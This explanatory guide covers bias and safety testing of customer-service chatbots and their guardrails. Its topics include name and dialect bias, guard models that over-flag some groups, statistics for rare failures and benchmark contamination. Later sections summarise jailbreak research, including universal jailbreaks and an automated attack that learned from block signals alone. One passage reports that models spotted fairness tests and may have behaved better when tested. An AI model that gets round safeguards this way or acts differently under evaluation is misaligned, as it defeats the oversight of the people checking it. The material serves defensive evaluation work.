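Across random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all the models. It was higher for open-ended tasks, at above 2% when GPT-3.5 wrote stories and below 1% for the other models. The team found no significant differences in reply quality by gender or race. The LLM's judgements matched people's less well on race than on gender, so the results on race are less certain. Because both names always came with the same prompt, the study could not detect bias against the way people write.

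Other tests have asked models to make decisions about people, with conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several. In one, Black women's names got the least advantageous advice across 42 prompt templates. In another, which used more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names.

The most thorough test of current models found almost no evidence of discrimination. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, to rate, accept or rank job applications, credit files and medical cases that differed only in the name. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 preplanned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, one or two would probably have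 looked significant by chance.

In hiring, the models shortlisted candidates with Black-sounding names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white-sounding names, a difference well within chance. The researchers also planted artificial disparities in the medical rankings, and their method detected the larger ones. They could not rule out small ranking penalties in lending and medicine.

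A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the same application under four names, the models always ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a fairness test 89% of the time. They also always ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. But a test like this reveals little about how they treat real applicants. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models identified the test only 2% of the time.

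Two more studies found small effects. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models and found slight differences in hiring scores, with white men's names scoring lowest. *EconEvals* (2025) gave six models 36 user names in a test of patience in economic choices. It found no significant difference by race and one small difference by gender, in Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

A name alone is therefore unlikely to change many of a current model's decisions. But the evidence comes mostly from models judging tidy applications without added instructions or documents, and a shop's chatbot has both. Morla and colleagues cite research in which instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simple prompts but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail.

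### Tests with dialect

Most customers don't state their race, but everyone writes in some dialect. The best-known study of how models respond to dialect is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a preprint later published in *Nature* the same year. It asked models, including GPT-4, to judge the writers of paired tweets in African American English and standard American English. The models were more likely to give speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. The same models expressed much more positive views when asked directly about African Americans. Training on human feedback did not remove the prejudice against the dialect and could widen the gap between how models judged its speakers and what they said about African Americans directly.

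Harvey and colleagues criticise the tweets used in that study because the crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions often made them more formal or removed swear words. In over 10% of cases, the original contained more swearing than its translation. Some of the measured prejudice may therefore be a reaction to swearing or informality. The sentencing decisions were also hypothetical, and shops don't use their chatbots to make such decisions.

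Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to measure something closer to ordinary use. They converted example questions published by Amazon into five other dialects of English. They also removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English.

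Leaving out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, stood out among the grammatical features. When asked product questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the question left out "is", it was wrong in 25 of 36 (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. A small test could reveal a gap this large.

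Amazon may have fixed this since. Software wrote the dialect versions, so the test measures how Rufus handles certain text, not how it treats real Black or Singaporean customers. It is still the clearest example of discrimination that no guardrail would detect. When a customer asks about one jacket and gets links to others, the reply is harmless, but the chatbot has served her worse than someone who asked the same question with the word "is" included.

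Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared dialect with stated identity, using two small open models. They asked the models to complete 2,219 text fragments about gender, race, religion and politics in one sentence each. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" than when the user said "White" instead of "Black". The other model, Qwen3-VL, never refused. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, only 38 were explicit blocks. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and a guardrail would have let them through.

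Haq and Saldías also report that dialect almost eliminated refusals, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". But the dialect prompts also left out the sentence about the user's race and job, and that omission probably explains most of the drop. Gemma evaded 630 requests when the user self-described as Black, 116 in African American English, and 95 in standard English with no self-description. African American English itself therefore seems to have given no advantage.

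Dialect can also cause errors in software that detects a customer's mood. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best emotion detectors wrongly predicted anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, for texts in African American English. A company that routes angry customers differently could therefore give a calm customer the wrong service because of her dialect.

### Guardrails that discriminate

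A guardrail can itself discriminate by blocking harmless messages from some groups more often than from others. Sabadin and colleagues summarise the early evidence. In 2019, researchers found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Another team found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

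Newer guard models still have trouble with reclaimed words and plain mentions of identity. In the audit *Policy Over Purpose*, at least five members of the relevant community labelled each of 300 posts. WildGuard classed every reclaimed slur as harmful and flagged nearly all the hostile posts too, so its verdict hardly depended on how the writer used the word. Across the systems tested, accuracy was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

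Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models on sentences from web pages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. Two linguistics students labelled a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guards flagged.

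All the sentences in this comparison had already triggered at least one older filter, such as a list of sexual words, so the rates would be much lower for ordinary messages. The sentences were also not matched pairs, so part of the gap may come from other differences in their content.

Training the answering model to refuse can have the same effect. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B responded to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by saying it could not give a reply that might seem discriminatory. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a model's refusal depends on the group a request mentions.

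Besides raising false alarms, a guard can fail to protect a group from abuse. Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors in eleven languages. Their harmless cases resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it, and their hateful cases contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows the results for three of these languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard, 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
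|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards flagged the fewest harmless cases in Hindi. A deployer who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the guards worked best for Hindi speakers, but they also missed far more of the abuse in Hindi. In Arabic, PolyGuard had its highest false alarm rate of all eleven languages and its second-highest miss rate. Native speakers could tell the hateful cases from the harmless ones fairly reliably, so the cases were readable.

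The people who wrote the paper work for or advise a company that sells detection software, but they used public tests and released their results. The guards were built to judge requests to an LLM, so detecting hate speech is not quite their intended task. The harmless test cases were also much harder to classify than most messages about parcels.

### Where the bias comes from

Much of this discrimination starts with the people who label the training examples. In research that Sabadin and colleagues cite, annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive once they knew it was probably in African American English. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated that dialect as more toxic and anti-Black remarks as less toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would learn to block messages from Black customers and let through insults against them.

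A classifier can also learn to treat words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of abuse if they appear mostly in abusive training examples. The filters that clean an LLM's training text can make this worse by removing ordinary text about the same groups. In Stranisci and colleagues' study, one list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people.

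Later training can add its own bias. Developers often use a reward model, which scores replies so that the LLM learns to prefer the better ones. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language. The reward models also steered conversations towards white mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American Language.

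### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to rebalance the training data by adding harmless messages that use the affected dialects or words, labeled by people who know the usage. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* reports that fine-tuning with dialect in mind made an emotion detector fairer on African American English without causing major errors on other text. The fine-tuned model still missed joy in that dialect 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English. The work is also expensive because each dialect needs its own annotators, and a deployer that rents its guard usually can't retrain it.

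Any deployer can check its threshold by group by running the guard on labelled messages from each group and comparing the rates of false alarms and misses. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that, if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group are enough to detect a group whose rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 are enough to detect a gap of 5 points. The deployer needs that many harmless messages per group to compare false alarms, and that many harmful ones to compare misses.

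If the guard flags too many harmless messages from one group, the deployer can raise the threshold for everyone, but more abuse will get through, including abuse of that group. A separate threshold for each dialect would require guessing a customer's dialect from a few words, and would weaken protection for anyone the software placed in the over-flagged group. For incoming messages, a higher threshold for everyone is often worth it, because the output guardrail still checks the reply.

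Rewriting the policy has a similar drawback. When *Policy Over Purpose* revised the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, the guard's F1 score for recognising such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the guard had become more lenient without getting better at telling reclaimed uses from hostile ones. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones.

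Another option is to give users some control. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tested a filter with two thresholds on 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind. It blocked replies that scored above 0.7 for toxicity, but let users choose whether to see those between 0.35 and 0.7. Everyone offered this choice looked at the reply, and in 68% of cases they allowed similar wording in future. The filter intervened 2.4 times per conversation instead of 4.8, and the average usability score rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100.

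The volunteers nevertheless felt less able to change the chatbot's replies than with the ordinary filter, perhaps because the choice had raised their expectations. Offering the choice also creates work for the people the filter treats worst. A shop would not want customers to unlock insults and screenshot them, but it could let someone whose own message was blocked send it to staff.

To get Lakisha her refund, which none of these changes to a guardrail would do, the shop can have ordinary software decide refunds by a fixed rule, such as a refund for any fault reported within 40 days. The model then only words the reply. The shop can also keep the customer's name out of the model's input and add it to the greeting afterwards. A fixed rule is less flexible with unusual cases. The model can also still misunderstand a complaint because of the customer's dialect, so the shop should keep running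 the paired test.

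## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A paired test of a few thousand conversations can detect a difference between refusal rates of 4% and 6%. But a chatbot may answer an ordinary question about a parcel with a slur only once in a million replies. A test of that size will almost certainly miss this failure, even though a busy chatbot will eventually produce it.

The formula for an attacker's repeated tries also gives the chance of at least one failure in n ordinary replies, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the failure rate per reply. For a one-in-a-million failure, the results are:

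| Replies | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

If a chatbot produces an offensive reply once in a million replies on average, a company that tests 10,000 replies before release has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and a 63% chance of at least one in its first million replies to customers.

### The rule of three

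A clean test does limit how common failures can be. Suppose n test replies contain no failures. If the failure rate p were high, this would be very unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot gives 10,000 test replies and none is offensive, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

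Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If 500 of the 10,000 clean replies were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh replies is 0.6%, twenty times the overall bound.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before trusting a report that it found none. For chatbots, that depends on how many offensive replies the grader catches. If a grader that catches only 80% of them finds none in n replies, the 95% upper bound on the rate of offensive replies rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8 × n).

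To show that failures are rarer than one in 100,000, a deployer needs:

n = 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 clean replies

With the 80% grader, the deployer needs 375,000 replies. If one failure turns up, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so even with a perfect grader the deployer needs about 470,000 replies for the same bound.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no failures should change a tester's beliefs by comparing two possible harm rates, one twice the other. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. After 520 prompts with no failures, the size of the well-known test set AdvBench, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for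 common harms but far too small for rare ones.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence per test. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One such campaign that fails provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts at the lower pair of rates. But a campaign that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often can't distinguish between them, however high its success rate.

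Reported failure rates of 0% are hard to compare because developers count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that an OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each, and a Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 tries depending on the task. A 0% reported without a total may also be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

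### GOV.UK Chat's 508 jailbreak attempts

According to GDS, GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped 508 jailbreak attempts among about 26,500 questions in its two pilots (23,838 on the web and 2,670 in the app). With no successes in 508 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/508, or about 0.6%, on the success rate per attempt.

That would still allow many successes in a national service. Attempts made up 1.9% of the pilots' questions. If the app's 563,000 registered users each asked ten questions a year and the share of attempts stayed the same, there would be about 108,000 attempts a year. If 0.6% of those succeeded, there would be more than 600 successes a year.

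The bound also rests on assumptions that the pilots probably did not meet. One is that GDS counted every jailbreak attempt, but GDS does not explain how it identified them. If it relied on the guardrails' own flags, it would have missed any jailbreak that evaded them and counted no successes, whatever the true rate. Two unnoticed successes would raise the bound to about 1.2%. Staff could have found some of these by reading answers, but they scored only 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions from the app.

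The rule also treats the attempts as independent, although someone whose trick fails often tries a variation of it. Suppose about 50 people made ten attempts each, and the outcomes of one person's attempts had a correlation of 0.5. The formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to 2.2 independent votes also works here:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

Each person's ten attempts then count as fewer than two independent attempts. The 508 attempts are equivalent to about 92 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3.2%.

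The pilot users had come to try a government service, and few were determined attackers. Before the web pilot, jailbreaks had succeeded in GDS's own testing, though GDS thought a typical user was highly unlikely to see harmful output. Tests by the AI Security Institute and a separate IT health check later found the chatbot resilient overall. According to DSIT, both also came with a warning that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. These tests are better evidence about skilled attackers than the pilots are, but an outsider can't use them to calculate a bound on the failure rate without knowing the number of attacks.

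Finally, the two pilots tested different systems. By the second, GDS had replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and enabled the chatbot to ask clarifying questions. GDS gives only the total number of attempts across both pilots. If the attempts were split in the same proportion as the questions, about 51 were made on the newer version, and the bound for that version is about 6%.

Data from the live service could quickly lower this bound. GDS reports that the service handled more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after its quiet launch. At the pilots' rate, about 290 of these would be jailbreak attempts. If people checked those attempts independently of the guardrails and found no successes, the bound for the current version would fall to about 1%, before any correction for repeated tries.

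### Replaying real conversations

The rule of three requires trials that resemble real use, and a deployer can get them by replaying its past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. An LLM then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team graded its real replies the same way to check their forecasts.

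OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation predicted 25 hateful and 37 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The real rates were 39 and 63. Across several releases, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a fault unrelated to offensive language.

The results also show that the risk can change substantially from one model to the next. The rate of hateful replies in four successive releases was 11, 38, 18 and 39 per 100,000, so a low rate that a deployer measured on one model may not apply to its successor.

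These rates come from a general-purpose assistant. A parcel firm's chatbot should produce fewer hateful replies, and the firm can check this by replaying its own customers' messages. A company without past conversations could start with public ones. In Williams and colleagues' tests, forecasts from a public collection of chats were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

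Replay can't detect the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate its experiments can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Asking the same question again

Most tests ask each question only once or a few times, so they can miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any jailbreaks. They first had each model answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then drew 10,000 random replies to each request. The table shows four of the models.

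| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A chatbot may receive the same request from 10,000 customers, so a failure too rare to appear in a single try can still reach one of them. Testing each request once also hides differences between models. Llama and Phi-4 look almost equally safe after one try, but over repeated tries Llama answered nearly three times as many requests harmfully as Phi-4.

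The wording of a request also affects the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another LLM write 25 versions of each request, without trying to trick the model. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% for the riskiest rewording, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". Finding no harmful answers to one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that the others are safe.

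Testing each prompt a few times gives a more reliable verdict than testing it once. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single Llama 3.1 8B reply matched the majority verdict from 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts, and the verdict from three replies matched it for 95%. But a majority verdict can hide a rare failure, since a prompt that produces one insult in 20 replies still counts as safe. Removing the randomness does not solve the problem either, as *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures at every randomness setting it tested, including a failure rate of about 5.5% at the lowest.

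### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Sampling many replies to the same question gives an estimate of the probability that a reply will be a failure, even if most are harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the question's elicitation probability. It uses the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value among many more questions.

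Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of questions, for example 1,000, from the kind that users will ask.
2. Estimate each question's elicitation probability p.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the share of questions scoring at least as high:

ln(share) = a × ψ + b

To predict p for the riskiest of n questions, the tester sets the share to 1/n, solves for ψ, and converts the result to p. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight at the top end.

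In terms of probabilities, a straight line means that the number of zeros shrinks by the same fraction whenever the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of questions in a test have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will continue to do so:

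| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured (invented example) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured (invented example) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no failures. According to the forecast, a set of a million questions will probably include one that produces an offensive reply about one time in fifteen.

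Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 questions would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the worse error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

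Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a tester can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. This takes little compute but ignores every other wording of the same answer. A smaller test sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5, although many of its questions already had fairly high elicitation probabilities.

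The method assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't account for customers who study the chatbot's refusals and adapt to them. It also fits its line to only ten scores, so one unusual question can change the slope. Nobody has checked the method on deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test.

Estimating very small probabilities by sampling is expensive, and Angell and colleagues found a way to reduce the cost. They alter a model's internal state to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference:

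estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

k is the number of sampled replies, p(x) is the probability that the real model writes reply x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. h(x) is 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version writes a certain insult 1% of the time and the real model writes it one time in a million, each appearance of that insult counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

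Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst among the other 70%, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting for new requests. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a deployer that rents its model usually lacks.

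*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures using only the model's replies. A program sends random prompts, keeps the ones with the most severe results, creates variations of them and repeats the process. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage exceed the next of four increasingly high severity thresholds, the estimated probability of exceeding all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. As few as 200 prompts were enough for an estimate.

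Eshra and colleagues have so far applied the method to replies that are far too long or repeat themselves, not to offensive ones. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often a failure will occur in real use. For most deployers, replaying customers' messages several times each is more practical.

### Expected harm by type of traffic

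A deployer can combine such estimates into the harm it should expect in a year. For each type of traffic, it multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = replies × rate of offensive drafts × share the guardrails miss × harm per offensive reply

The example below uses a delivery firm whose chatbot sends a million replies a year. Ordinary customers ask about their parcels, provocative ones swear at the chatbot or bait it, and adversarial users try jailbreaks. All the input figures are assumptions, and only the last two columns are calculated.

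| Traffic | Replies (assumed) | Offensive drafts (assumed) | Missed by guardrails (assumed) | Harm per reply, in units (assumed) | Offensive replies sent | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Provocative | 19,000 | 0.2% | 30% | 5 | 11 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | | | 43 | 227 |

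The miss rates are for all the guardrails combined, so they already account for outputs that more than one guardrail misses. An unprovoked insult counts double because it hurts the customer. An attacker who provokes an insult is hurt little by it but is likely to publish it.

The model drafts about 98 offensive replies in total, or roughly 10 per 100,000. This rate is about a tenth of the combined hate and harassment rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The lower rate seems plausible for a chatbot that mostly discusses parcels.

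On these assumptions, adversarial users send 0.1% of the messages and account for two-thirds of the harm, so the firm should work on its defences against jailbreaks first. But this conclusion depends on how often ordinary messages produce offensive drafts, which is the hardest rate to measure. If the firm has tested 10,000 ordinary messages and seen no offensive drafts, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, thirty times the assumed rate. At that rate, 59 ordinary customers would receive an offensive reply, and the expected harm from ordinary traffic would be 588 units instead of 20, nearly four times the harm from attacks.

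The other two rates are much easier to estimate. If they are near the assumed values, 5,000 provocative messages would produce about ten offensive drafts, and 1,000 attacks would produce about 50. For ordinary traffic, the firm would need 300,000 clean drafts to confirm that the rate is no higher than the table's. It can generate drafts by replaying past messages, and would learn more about where to spend its money from doing so than from running another thousand attacks.

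## New attacks and the gaps in safety testing

The delivery firm's estimate assumes that its guardrails miss 60% of the offensive drafts that adversarial users provoke. The firm could measure this rate by trying published jailbreaks on its chatbot, but the result would probably be too low. Its guard model may have been trained on those same jailbreaks. Attackers also change their methods when a guardrail stops them, which a fixed set of prompts can't reproduce.

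### Test prompts that leak into training data

Researchers publish their test prompts so that others can repeat their experiments, and developers may then collect those prompts along with other training data. This problem is called contamination, which *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model's exposure during training to test items or close paraphrases of them. A contaminated guard can score well on familiar prompts and still miss new ones.

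Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, compared with 91.0% of the public ones.

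The other guards also did worse on the new prompts, partly because of how Young put the two sets together. The public set includes 500 harmless conversations, which most guards rarely flag, while only ten of the new prompts are harmless. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much better on the public set. The last two columns of the table correct for this by counting only harmful prompts. They are calculated from Young's results, assuming each guard handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts in general.

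| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught a far smaller share of the new harmful prompts than of the earlier ones. The new set is small, but its margin of error of about 8 percentage points is much smaller than a drop of 61 points. Llama Guard 3 missed about four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent drop almost disappears.

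Young argues that deployers should choose guards by how well they generalise to new prompts, and gives IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 as the best example. Granite Guardian caught more of the new attacks than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard did, but it missed about half the harmful prompts in both sets. It also classified only 66% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with more than 90% for the other two, which would make it a poor choice for customer service.

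Contamination could explain the drops. Many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so the developers of later guards had time to train on them. These jailbreaks were not easy, since the ten guards together misjudged more than half of them, but Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught most. Those two may have learned from similar examples, or they may simply be better guards.

The new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote 75 of the 145 to look like research or ordinary business, and acknowledges possibly favouring styles that seemed likely to work. The guards misclassified 97% of the business prompts, compared with 9% to 28% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a public collection of mostly blunt requests. One of the new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or secrets). Many readers would consider that a legitimate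 question, so a guard that allows it has arguably made no mistake.

Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare public prompts with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Both explanations probably contribute, and either way, a high score on public prompts is weak evidence that a guard will recognise an unfamiliar attack. The same caution applies to Hu's Safety-Flag comparison, which used seven public benchmarks. None of Young's new categories is about offensive language, so the study doesn't show how well these guards would recognise a new kind of insult.

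A deployer can avoid the problem by writing its own offensive prompts and keeping them private. If it sends them to a model run by an outside provider, it should check whether the provider trains on customers' messages. It should also replace some of the prompts periodically, because its staff will tune the guardrails until the chatbot passes the tests that use the old prompts.

Someone should read the guard's raw output as well as its score. In Young's test, Granite Guardian 3.2 answered the request instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Some of those answers contained the content the guard was supposed to block. Customers don't normally see a guard's output, but software that searches it for the word "unsafe" may treat the message as safe if the guard's answer doesn't contain that word.

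### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures how well a defence handles known attacks, and its results can differ greatly from the defence's performance against a real attacker, who reads the refusal and tries something else. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of stacked safeguards, the guard model that stopped almost all attacks from an automated search hardly slowed an attacker that revised its requests after reading the replies.

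The most extensive public evidence on skilled attackers comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that also tested GOV.UK Chat. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of work on more than 30 leading systems. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards they tested.

Jailbreaking now takes more effort, at least for some models. The report compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to break the second, which required a new attack. Once found, the jailbreaks worked about equally well, on 98% of requests to the first model and 89% of requests to the second.

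Those times are for requests about biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else. For another model, the institute needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes to find one for a different kind of harm. One reason for the difference is that developers may add a monitoring model that covers only one category. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, attributed the improvements to investment in engineering, not to more intelligent models.

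The institute does not name the other kind of harm, so 10 minutes is not an estimate of how long it takes to extract a slur. But a model that resists questions about pathogens may not resist someone who wants it to insult a customer, because developers have much less reason to spend a year defending against insults.

The UK AI Security Institute has continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. In February, its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of guards around its models, and past the classifier that checks messages to OpenAI's GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system, with only one complete success. The automated attack learned only from whether the system blocked each message. Before the attack, Anthropic's system scored 0% on a set of harmful questions, where a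 higher score means the answers contain more of the forbidden technical detail. With the attack and some further prompting, it scored 68%, and OpenAI's scored 76%.

The attack cost only $330 to run against one system and $210 against the other, but it took months to develop and sent more than 600,000 queries to each, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Nobody is likely to put in that much work to make a parcel company's chatbot swear. But a prankster can still learn from refusals in the same way on a small scale, because each one shows which wording to avoid.

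The pattern has continued in later models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.5 for malicious hacking requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every such request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

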